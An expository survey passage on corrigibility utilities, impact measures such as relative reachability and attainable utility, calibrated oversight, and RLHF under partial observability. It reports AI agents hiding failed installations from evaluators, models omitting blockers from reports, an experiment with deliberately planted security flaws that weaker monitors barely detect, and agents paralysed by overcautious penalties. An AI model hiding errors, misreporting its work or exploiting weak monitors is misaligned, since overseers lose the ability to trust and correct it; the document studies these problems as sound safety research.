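The gaps between the weights must be large enough that no task payoff can make up for a failure to wait. In the file deletion game, where task payoffs lie between −5 and 5, weights of 23, 13, 12, 11 and 1 are enough if the smallest non-zero impact penalty is 1. Waiting instead of acting then raises the total by at least

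2 × 23 − 2 × 12 − 11 − 2 × 5 = 1

whatever the state is and however the human replies. The machine therefore always waits, no matter who knows what, and the odd results of Garber and colleagues disappear. But it waits because waiting earns a reward, and would do so even if it were certain what the human wanted.

If the machine sends no messages, this policy earns 1 in the file deletion game, less than the 7/4 that is possible without the guarantee. But Nayebi's machine can send messages. If reporting the type of code carries no impact penalty, the machine will report it, and the payoff rises to 2.

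Waiting doesn't guarantee a good result. In one of Nayebi's examples, the action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The machine is perfectly corrigible, but the human still gets −2. To prove that the human benefits on average, Nayebi assumes that the human switches the machine off whenever she expects the action to be worse than shutdown, and that the expected value of shutdown is not negative. The human doesn't have to see the state, but her expectations have to be good enough.

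### What the machine's beliefs must get right

The guarantee of deference is the most secure because U₁ depends only on the machine's own move. The designer must still be able to recognise that move, which is easy in a game where "wait" is a labelled option.

U₂ depends on the machine having accurate beliefs. It compares the probability that the switch works after the machine's move with the probability if the machine had done nothing. If a software update breaks the switch but the machine still thinks it has a 99% chance of working, U₂ registers no loss. This can't happen in the one-round game, because waiting leaves the switch intact by definition. The 2025 version assumed that nothing in the world would change if the machine did nothing, so the machine could lose utility when someone else disconnected the switch. Nayebi's February 2026 version instead compares against a prediction of how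 the world would change without the machine's intervention.

Truthfulness is harder, because U₃ depends on a state the machine can't see. Nayebi's proof replaces false sentences with true ones, but the machine doesn't always know which sentences are false. With the weights above, a 1% chance of saying something false lowers the machine's expected utility by 0.01 × 2 × 12 = 0.24. If the sentence would probably help the human make a much better decision, saying it could still raise the machine's expected utility overall. The proof seems to work only for a machine that says only things it is sure of, such as its own observations.

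Nayebi also allows for utilities that a system has learned imperfectly. The probability of failure (acting without approval, lying or having a high impact) is at most a constant times the error. For the weights above, the constant is 7/3, so guaranteeing a probability below 1% requires an error below about 0.0043. The abstract describes the errors as mean-squared, but the theorem uses the largest error over all possible histories. These histories include the hidden state, so nobody could measure the largest error directly without seeing that state. Larger weights widen the safety margins, but they also magnify any error in the utilities they multiply.

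The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds, because the margins must outweigh everything that could happen later. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist when the discount factor γ is below 1/3, and suggests limiting the size of rewards when it is higher. The true limit appears to be lower. The margin for caution can be no larger than the weight on U₄, while all four safety weights, each at least as large as U₄'s, count twice in later rounds. So γ / (1 − γ) must be below 1/8, which means γ must be below 1/9. With a discount factor of 0.1, five rounds multiply the bound on the probability of failure by 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111. The multi-round theorem also covers any new agents the machine creates, which utility indifference failed to keep under control, but only if they inherit the same five utilities.

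### Acts, instructions and strict priority

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, start from Savage's framework. Their states are short written descriptions of what is unknown in the problem. In their example, a shop must decide whether to refund a customer, and a state records the item's price, whether the item is defective, and whether the customer is telling the truth. The machine learns a utility function over acts, such as "refund immediately", from the human's choices between them, without separating her beliefs from her tastes.

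They first confirm the original result in this setting. If the human is rational, deferring to her is always at least as good as the alternatives. If she makes mistakes, the machine has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain about her utilities. In 1,000 simulations with 30 error-prone choices each, a machine that kept only its best estimate of her utilities never deferred.

A rational human can look irrational when she is forced to choose between options. Suppose one option scores 9 for profit and 3 for customer goodwill, and another scores 5 and 8. She picks the second when profit has a weight of 0.5 (6.5 against 6) and the first when it has a weight of 0.6 (6.6 against 6.2). If her weights vary a little from day to day, so will her choices, and a machine without uncertainty will treat this as error and bypass her. Benavoli and colleagues object that the preference data used to train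 language models usually forces such choices. They would let people answer that two options are incomparable, and have the machine learn a separate utility for each consideration. No alternative is then better than deferring to a rational human on every consideration, though deferring isn't necessarily the best option, because acting may be better on one consideration and worse on another.

To model shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues add to each act whether the machine shuts down and whether the human has told it to. They assume that preferences about shutdown and preferences about the task don't affect each other, so the two utilities add up. They then prove that the utility of shutting down must depend on the human's instruction if the machine is never to block a shutdown she wants or cause one she doesn't. If the training data leave out the instruction, the machine learns to favour whichever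 outcome people chose more often, regardless of what the human tells it.

The reward for obeying must also be larger than anything the machine could gain on its tasks. If the machine could gain up to 10 per task by disobeying, the reward must exceed 30 for three tasks and 1,000 for a hundred, so no finite reward is enough for every number of tasks. An infinite reward would make all obedient acts equally good, so the machine would have no reason to do its tasks well. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic utility, which compares acts by obedience first and by task value only when obedience is equal. Such preferences are "non-Archimedean", meaning here that no number of task gains can outweigh obedience.

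Strict priority prevents the trade-offs that Nayebi's finite weights allow, but it works badly under uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues observe that a machine that gives absolute priority to not killing anyone might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee, because driving always carries some risk. They think strict priority suits shutdown better because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. But the same problem would arise if the machine were unsure whether it could obey a future instruction, since even a tiny increase in its chances of obeying would then outweigh any amount of useful work.

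None of this solves the problem of different observations. In the file deletion game, a human on version 2.0 prefers to run the code because she expects a payoff of 2. If it is legacy code, the payoff is −1, but only the machine can see which kind it is. Her preference reflects what she believes as well as what she wants, so a machine that learns only the preference may run code she would reject if she could see it. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that such differences in belief undermine their guarantees, and leave the problem to future work on games in which the human and the machine have different utilities.

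## Impact measures

One of Nayebi's five utilities rewards a machine for having little impact, which requires a way to measure impact. Such a utility is attractive because a designer who wants a robot to deliver a cup can't list everything in the room that it should leave alone. An impact measure instead applies one general penalty for how much the agent changes the world, or changes what can be achieved in it.

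Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

r − β × d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task. The baseline s′ is a state to compare the present state s with, the deviation measure d turns the comparison into a number, and the weight β sets how much that number counts. With a suitable weight, an agent will take a few extra seconds to walk around a vase but will still break eggs if its task is to make an omelette.

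### Comparing descriptions of the world

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from whole worlds. Their AI maximises

U = u − μR

where u is a bounded utility for the task, R is the penalty and μ is its weight. The baseline is a world in which the AI never starts. To give that world a definite probability, the signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Call the event that the signal gets through X.

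Comparing complete worlds doesn't work as a measure of impact, because everything the AI does or fails to do moves some particles, and the differences grow with time. The set of complete worlds possible with the AI on therefore has no overlap with the set possible with it off. A penalty based on that overlap would be at its maximum both for an AI that filters spam and for one that conquers the planet.

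Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world w by a list V_w of millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange and the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io. Two worlds with the same list count as the same. One candidate for R is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any list:

R = max |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not X)|

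Nobody has to measure these facts, because they only define which worlds count as the same, and the AI estimates the probabilities. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of them. Designers have to leave out facts that directly reveal whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use. Using probabilities also means that accidental effects don't count as high impact. If the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then decides a close election, its impact is still low by Armstrong and Levinstein's standard, since many minor events could have swung the result.

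Because R is the largest difference, adding unrelated facts to the list can make R smaller. Suppose the vase is certain to survive if the robot is off, and survives with probability 0.8 if the robot takes the short route. If the list contains only the vase, R is 0.2. If it also contains ten unrelated coin tosses, each description splits into 1,024 equally likely ones, and R falls to about 0.0002. Adding up the differences instead of taking the largest would avoid this. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of the formula.

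They are more worried about the weight, μ. Designers could begin with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But one small reduction might take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may even be no safe range, since the news that the AI had acted could itself influence economic policy or later AI research.

One proposal for limiting an AI's impact makes exceptions for effects that people want. In one design, two AIs calculate where to aim a laser at an asteroid. Each supplies one coordinate and measures its impact as if the other AI were off. Since the laser would miss with only one correct coordinate, each AI counts its own impact as low, and together they deflect the asteroid. The design fails if the AIs can notice each other.

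### Choosing a baseline

A world without the AI is only one possible baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compare three and find that each can lead to strange behaviour:

| Baseline | The present state is compared with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | In a sushi restaurant, the agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it |
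| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects its reward, and puts the vase back to be broken |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | A self-driving car can spill coffee without penalty, because it would crash if it did nothing |

An agent that compares everything with the starting state has a reason to stop a customer from eating a meal, because eating it is an irreversible change. The inaction baseline instead compares the world with what would have happened without the agent, so an agent that saves a vase from breaking is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole.

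*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise version, which penalises each action once, when the agent takes it. This version needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the new baseline. The agent therefore has to compare two predictions of what would happen if it did nothing from now on, one with its latest action and one without.

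The last two baselines describe events that never happen, so no sensor can measure them. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment to calculate them in their experiments.

### Relative reachability

A simple measure of deviation is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But this reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase has nothing more to lose by breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead, which averages the loss over all states x:

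d(s; s′) = (1 / |S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. The penalty is then the fraction of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

In the cup world, suppose that the robot can always bring the cup back and reconnect the button, but can't mend the vase or return the grain of dust to its place. Delivering the cup then costs nothing. The other penalties depend on what the description includes:

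| The description covers | The robot has | States out of reach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, vase, button | Broken the vase | 4 of 8 | 1/2 |
| Cup, vase, button, dust | Broken the vase | 8 of 16 | 1/2 |
| Cup, vase, button, dust | Moved the grain | 8 of 16 | 1/2 |
| Cup, vase, button, dust | Done both | 12 of 16 | 3/4 |
| What the camera shows | Broken the vase | 0 of 4 | 0 |

More detailed states give the dust as much importance as the vase, while camera pictures give the vase none.

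The dust can also make it impossible to find a good weight. Suppose a delivered cup is worth 1 and the robot pays the penalty once, at the end of its trip. Without the dust, the short route is worth 1 − 0.2 × β/2 on average and the long route 0.9, so the robot takes the long route for any β above 1. Now suppose that both routes move the grain. The expected penalty is 0.5β for the long route and 0.8 × 0.5β + 0.2 × 0.75β = 0.55β for the short one:

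- The short route is worth 1 − 0.55β.
- The long route is worth 0.9 − 0.5β.
- Staying put is worth 0.

The long route beats the short one only if β is above 2, but at those values staying put is better than either. As β increases, the robot switches directly from endangering the vase to doing nothing, the kind of jump Armstrong and Levinstein feared.

Each further grain that the robot irreversibly moves halves the penalty added by breaking the vase. After ten grains, the robot can reach only 1/1,024 of the states, so breaking the vase adds only 1/2,048. With complete world states, the robot could almost never restore an exact arrangement of atoms. Any action would therefore rule out nearly every state it could have reached after doing nothing, and the penalty would hardly distinguish one action from another.

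Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people care more about reaching some states than others. One could also average over events instead of states. The cup world has six simple events: the cup is or isn't delivered, the vase is or isn't intact, and the button is or isn't connected. Breaking the vase makes one of the six unreachable, which gives a penalty of 1/6. A second vase would add two events to the list, and breaking both vases would give twice the penalty of breaking one. The dust adds no penalty if nobody lists it. Averaging over events keeps the idea of reachability and avoids the problem with detail, but it brings back part of the list that impact measures were supposed to replace.

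The exact calculation also requires the reachability of every state from every other. For the office robot of Boutilier and colleagues, which has 400 states, that would mean 160,000 values. Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure only in small gridworlds, where it worked well with the stepwise baseline. They suggest using a set of representative states for larger environments.

### Attainable utility

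Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces the list of states with a list of goals. For each auxiliary reward function R_i, let Q_i(s, a) be the total discounted reward the agent could earn by taking action a and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, then

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), so the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. The agent never pursues the auxiliary goals, but it loses reward if an action changes how well it could pursue them. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, partly to give the agent less reason to escape a shutdown. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one auxiliary goal for each state and a penalty only for losses.

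Turner and colleagues argue that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes with the ability to achieve others, so they don't assume that the auxiliary goals include the right one. A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine becomes worse at making many products, probably including whatever its designers turn out to want. In the gridworld experiments, the auxiliary goals were random numbers assigned to states, and five such goals were enough to prevent side effects.

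Whether this protects the vase depends on the domain of the auxiliary goals. Suppose each goal assigns independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is so close to 1 that only the best outcome the robot can reach and keep matters. The best of N such numbers is N/(N + 1) on average. If an action halves the number of outcomes within reach, the average falls to N/(N + 2), and with many goals PENALTY / SCALE is 1/(N + 2):

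| The auxiliary goals assign numbers to | Breaking the vase | Moving the grain |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 states | 1/18 | 1/18 |
| The 4 combinations of cup and vase | 1/6 | 0 |
| The 4 camera pictures | 0 | 0 |

Goals that ignore the vase don't protect it, while goals over detailed states protect it slightly but protect the dust just as much. With 300 facts instead of four, the penalty for breaking the vase would be about 5 × 10^−91. A larger λ could make up for the penalty's small size, but it would still protect the vase and the dust equally.

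Turner later argued in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that researchers had replaced the question of which events have a big impact with the easier question of how different two world states are. In Turner's view, people find an event important because it changes how well they can get what they want. Being locked in a room or failing a crucial test changes few objects but matters a great deal. Conversely, a commenter pointed out that moving a pile of money from the moon to Alpha Centauri would make little difference to someone who couldn't reach it in either place. Turner accepts that something must differ physically for an event to have an impact, but most physical differences have no impact.

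Another commenter objected that no agent compares full physical descriptions. A useful agent's internal model would ignore the air it displaces and include people if they could affect its plans, so comparing model states might work. This is a good reply to the argument about atoms, but such a model includes only what matters for the agent's own task, so the cup robot's model could leave out the vase.

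A third comment raised a difficulty for Turner's own account. People's utilities are functions of variables in their models of the world, and some of these variables correspond to nothing real. For example, someone may care whether ghosts are happy. If an AI preserved what people expected to achieve, it could do so by deceiving them. If it tried to preserve what they could really achieve, it would have to decide what that means for goals that involve ghosts. Turner agreed that the definition was not precise enough to serve as an AI's objective. AUP tries to avoid the problem by penalising an agent for gaining or losing its own abilities, without reference to what anyone believes.

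Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, measure harm directly by human preferences. They use two reference points: the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η × V_unrelated + (1 − η) × V_baseline

In the gridworld example, the baseline is worth about 7.8 and an unrelated course of events is worth 0, so any performance of 3.9 or less is at least 0.5-catastrophic. A robot that knocks over a vase scores slightly below the baseline, which is harmful but not catastrophic. Relative reachability has no such scale, since it gives every irreversible yes/no fact the same weight. But the definition of catastrophe relies on people's true preferences, so it is more useful for stating theorems about AI risk than as a penalty for an agent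 to calculate.

### The SafeLife experiments

The first tests of AUP used gridworlds with a few dozen states. Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test and concluded that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. SafeLife is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. An agent earns rewards for tasks such as building grey patterns or removing red cells. Green cells don't affect the rewards, and the side-effect score measures how much the agent's presence has changed the green patterns by the end.

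A random number for each of SafeLife's billions of states would be impossible to learn from. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, let a neural network supply a single auxiliary goal:

1. For 100,000 steps, the agent moved at random while the network learned to compress each view of the game, 25 cells by 25, into one number. This number became the auxiliary reward.
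2. For the next million steps, a second network learned how much of this reward the agent could obtain from each situation.
3. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent learned its task with the AUP penalty, while the weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

One baseline used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train agents on the task reward alone. Another used a naive penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value.

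| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward, relative to PPO | The naive penalty, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher | Also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

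The naive penalty compares a description of the current world with one of the starting state. In the first three tasks, little changes unless the agent changes it, so this comparison indicates damage well. In the fourth, the world keeps changing by itself, and agents with the naive penalty wandered erratically. AUP was the only method useful on all four tasks, although it prevented only a quarter of the damage on the second.

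These results are compatible with the zero for camera pictures in the cup world. The auxiliary reward depended only on what the agent saw, but the green cells were visible in that view. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the attainable value of most reward functions, so almost any of them could be used to detect the damage. That explanation works only for damage that leaves some trace in the agent's observations or affects what the agent can later bring about in them, so it doesn't cover a vase broken outside the camera's view.

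The method was also sensitive to its settings. A random projection of the picture in place of the learned encoding cut side effects by 48% on the fourth task but made little difference on the others. With a final weight of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and with higher weights it stopped moving. The main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on, but when every game took place on a new level, an encoding of 16 numbers could still reduce side effects significantly without reducing the reward.

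### Letting the weight adjust itself

Choosing the weight in advance remains difficult, even with good auxiliary goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it while the agent is working. They also drop the requirement that the auxiliary numbers measure attainable reward. Each number q_i(s, a) can be any score for an action, such as a weaker AI model's opinion of it. If a₀ is a safe baseline action, the penalty is

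Δ(s, a) = Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

and the agent picks the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a). After each action, someone reports a loss ℓ between 0 (no harm) and 1. The weight then changes by

η × (ℓ − α)

where α is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, one harmful action raises the weight by 0.285, and it takes 19 harmless ones to bring it back down.

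The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. Above some threshold λ̄, the penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain, so it always takes the baseline action. The baseline never causes harm, so the weight can't climb more than one step above λ̄. This limits the number of harmful actions, and after T actions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀) / η + 1) / T

where λ₀ is the initial weight. The proof makes no assumption about which situations the agent meets, even if an opponent chooses them.

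The threshold depends on how well the scores distinguish harmful actions from the baseline. Suppose the agent can never gain more than 1 over the baseline, and every other action has a penalty of at least 0.5. Then λ̄ is at most 2, and if the weight starts at 0, the average loss after 300 actions exceeds α by no more than 0.026. If a tempting harmful action has a penalty of only 0.01, λ̄ rises to 100 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it doesn't usefully limit the loss until the agent has taken more actions. If the penalty is zero, no weight will prevent the action. The theorem therefore assumes that every action except the baseline has a positive penalty.

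Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, the experimenters told it to hide a security flaw in the patch that took the most effort. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it with four randomly chosen files from the project. The patch that took the least effort was the baseline.

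| Target rate α | Selected patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved | Problems a random mixture would solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% | |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | |

The rates stayed close to their targets, as the theorem predicts. The last column gives, for comparison, the score of an agent that picks the high-effort patch at random just often enough to deploy the same share of flaws, and otherwise uses the baseline. The overseers' scores beat the random agent's by fewer than four problems out of 300. So the calibration worked, but there is little sign that the overseers could tell which patches were dangerous.

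In a text adventure game with ethical choices, the method did better. With a target of 15%, the violation rate fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agent scored about as many points as it did without a penalty. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2%, probably because 100 moves were too few for the excess to disappear.

The method needs no description of the world state, but someone has to find out whether each action did harm. The experimenters knew because they had planted the flaws themselves. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that such information is often sparse or unreliable outside experiments. They show that the guarantee still holds under moderate noise and delay, but say that a method for controlling an average rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. If the cup robot's owner had only the camera pictures, they would never report a loss for the vase, so the weight would keep falling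 until the robot took the short route every time.

### Dangers that the sensors miss

Modern robots often plan with a learned world model, a neural network that compresses sensor readings into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. This resembles Hibbard's proposal to define utility on a model's internal states. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests whether such states contain the information a robot needs to avoid harm. The study uses safety constraints, which forbid certain states outright, but an impact penalty that relied on the same internal states would also fail to account for harms they don't represent.

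In one experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72 °C. A safety filter used the world model to decide when to override the robot's default of leaving the pan in place.

| The model learned from | The robot's sensors when deployed | Pan lifted, in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | Ordinary camera | 15% |
| Ordinary and infrared images | Both cameras | 100% |
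| Ordinary and infrared images | Ordinary camera | 100% |

The third robot had no infrared camera while working, but during training its model had to predict infrared images from ordinary ones. This apparently taught it that lifting the pan prevents overheating. It still couldn't tell how hot the wax was, so it intervened earlier than the second robot and at more variable temperatures. A test found no more information about the danger in its internal state than in the first robot's.

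In the other experiment, a robot was supposed to tilt an opaque bottle, either empty or full of rice, without spilling anything. The model with only a camera recognised spills once they happened, but it put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also had a touch sensor made this mistake only once in 50 trials. Kim and colleagues then adjusted how readily each robot would stop, so that both spilled in 14% of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, which was safe to tilt, the robot with the touch sensor went ahead in 60% of trials and the other in only 18%.

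Designers can partly compensate for a missing observation, with extra caution as the drawback, but only if they know what is missing. In the cup world, a second camera pointed at the vase during training might teach the robot's model that the short route is risky, even if the owner later removed the camera. But an owner who had never thought about the vase would have had no reason to install the camera.

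Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, regards observability as a general objection to impact measures. The paper names relative reachability and attainable utility, and argues that because such measures require observable states, they are hard to apply to advanced agents in open-ended environments. Nobody can observe the full state of such an environment, and nobody knows which features would warn of a global catastrophe. How much force this has depends on the measure:

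| Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Relative reachability, in its exact form | The full state, every state reachable from it, and a simulator for the baseline |
| AUP with random goals over states | The full state, and learned values for each goal |
| AUP in SafeLife | The agent's own view of the game |
| Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty | No measurements, but good probability estimates for an enormous number of facts |
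| Overman and Bayati's penalty | Scores that distinguish harmful actions from the baseline, and reports of harm |

The objection is decisive against the first measure in any realistic setting, and it applies almost as strongly to the second. It doesn't apply in the same form to the others, because an agent can calculate them without observing the whole state. However, they may miss harm that doesn't show up in the information they use. This problem is harder to notice because the agent still gets a penalty value for every action, and that value is low when the harm is missed.

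Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take without human supervision. If experience shows that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators could permit sequences of T actions. The agent always knows its own actions, so this rule doesn't depend on the state of the world. Osogami presents it as a baseline for regulating agents that might cause a global catastrophe, and acknowledges that longer sequences aren't always more dangerous. For smaller harms, length can be a poor guide to risk, since a strict limit might allow the cup robot to take the short route past the vase but not the long route around it.

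## Reward models and what the evaluator can see

Overman and Bayati's self-adjusting penalty works only if someone reports which actions did harm. Training with a reward model depends even more on human judgement, because the whole goal comes from those judgements. A reward model is a learned function that predicts how people would rate a behaviour or a text. When developers can recognise what they want but can't write it down, they train an AI system to earn high predicted ratings. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

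### Learning from comparisons

People can't easily put a number on how good a text is. Developers therefore usually show an evaluator two texts, or two records of what an agent did, and ask which is better. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the standard assumption about the answers. The evaluator picks record h over record h′ with probability

P(h over h′) = σ(β × (G(h) − G(h′))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

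The return function G gives the total reward for a whole record, and β measures how reliably the evaluator picks the better of two records. With β = 1, the evaluator picks the better record 73% of the time when its return is higher by 1, and 95% of the time when its return is higher by 3.

Training fits the reward model's scores to the evaluator's choices by adjusting the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. For each comparison, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the evaluator's choice. If the model gave the first text 73%, the loss is 0.31 if the evaluator picked that text and 1.31 if the evaluator picked the other. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. If the evaluator sees everything and their choices fit the formula, unlimited choices determine G up to an added constant.

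The finished reward model takes in a text or a log and returns a number. It seems to be one of the least demanding proposals because it needs no description of the world. Developers, however, usually care about what the text describes or brings about, such as whether the software now works. A high score indicates a good outcome only if the evaluators judged correctly, and they often can't see what they are judging. As Lang and colleagues point out, people who rate ChatGPT's answers don't see the web pages it read. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) recall an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes rewarded it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball.

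### Hidden failures and wasteful displays

Lang and colleagues study an evaluator who sees a sequence of observations o and forms beliefs about the sequence of states s that produced it. The evaluator then judges the observations by their average return:

G_obs(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

B(s | o) is the probability that the evaluator assigns to s after seeing o. The evaluator's choices follow the same formula as before, with G_obs in place of G. A developer who assumes that the evaluator sees everything will therefore train a reward model on how good things look to the evaluator.

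In the paper's main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Installing the driver gives a reward of 1, installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages to keep a failure out of the log, but a hidden failure subtracts 1 more. The evaluator sees only the log. If the log shows the driver but not CUDA, either the agent stopped after installing the driver or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the failure.

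Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the evaluator thinks such a silent log conceals a failure with probability 0.5. The silent log then looks worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. An agent that suppresses errors gets a visible success half the time and a silent log otherwise, which looks worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. In fact it is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3. The table compares this case with one in which CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time and the evaluator suspects a hidden failure with probability 0.9:

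| After installing the driver, the agent | Success 50%, suspicion 50%: true value | How it looks | Success 10%, suspicion 90%: true value | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors. In the second, the agent should stop, but stopping looks suspicious, so to show that it isn't hiding anything, it attempts an installation that will probably fail.

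Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, RLHF must produce at least one of them whenever it leads to a worse policy. How good a policy looks equals how good it is, plus the average amount the evaluator overestimates it, minus the average amount the evaluator underestimates it. A learned policy that looks better than the best policy but is worse must therefore increase the overestimation or reduce the underestimation. The proof doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

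The gap would close if the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about its environment. An evaluator who knew that the agent always suppresses errors would treat every silent log as a failure and correctly value hiding errors at 3. Lang and colleagues consider this much knowledge unrealistic.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a recent example of unreported failure. In two tests, the two models, released in November 2026, failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may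 not be what the user intended (*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

The theory predicts omissions like these if graders see a final report but not the missing file. The omissions don't establish that the graders' limited view is the cause, because a model might also leave out an obstacle it considers unimportant. Training the same model with graders who can inspect the files could distinguish the two explanations.

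### Recovering what the evaluator wants

Suppose a developer knows what the evaluator would believe after seeing each log. The developer can then look for rewards that would lead someone with those beliefs to make the same choices. Several reward functions may fit. Lang and colleagues prove that two return functions produce the same choices exactly when they differ by a constant plus some function G′ that meets two conditions:

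- Some assignment of rewards to states produces G′.
- The average of G′ under the evaluator's beliefs is zero for every sequence of observations.

The set of all such functions is called the ambiguity. If this set contains only the zero function, the choices determine the return function up to a constant.

The CUDA example still contains a dangerous ambiguity, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, adding 100 to the value of a success with errors suppressed and subtracting 100 from the value of a success with errors logged leaves the average unchanged, so no comparison changes. But an agent trained on the altered values would suppress errors, even though the developer had modelled the evaluator's beliefs perfectly.

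In a second example, the ambiguity can be resolved. An agent installs Python, worth 1, and can then try to install NumPy, worth another 5. By default, NumPy appears in the log only if its installation fails, so a log without it may mean either success or no attempt. If the evaluator is 90% sure that it means success, they value stopping after Python at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.5, although it is worth only 1. Standard RLHF therefore teaches the agent to stop after Python. But the evaluator's judgements of other logs, including those that show a failed installation, are enough to work out that stopping is worth 1. The developer can then solve 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × x = 5.5 and find that installing both packages with no NumPy message in the log is worth 6.

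Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator in two versions of each example. Standard RLHF produced a suboptimal policy in all four cases. Training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs produced the best policy in three and failed in the CUDA case with the 50% success rate. They attributed its success in the other CUDA case, where the ambiguity also remained, to luck.

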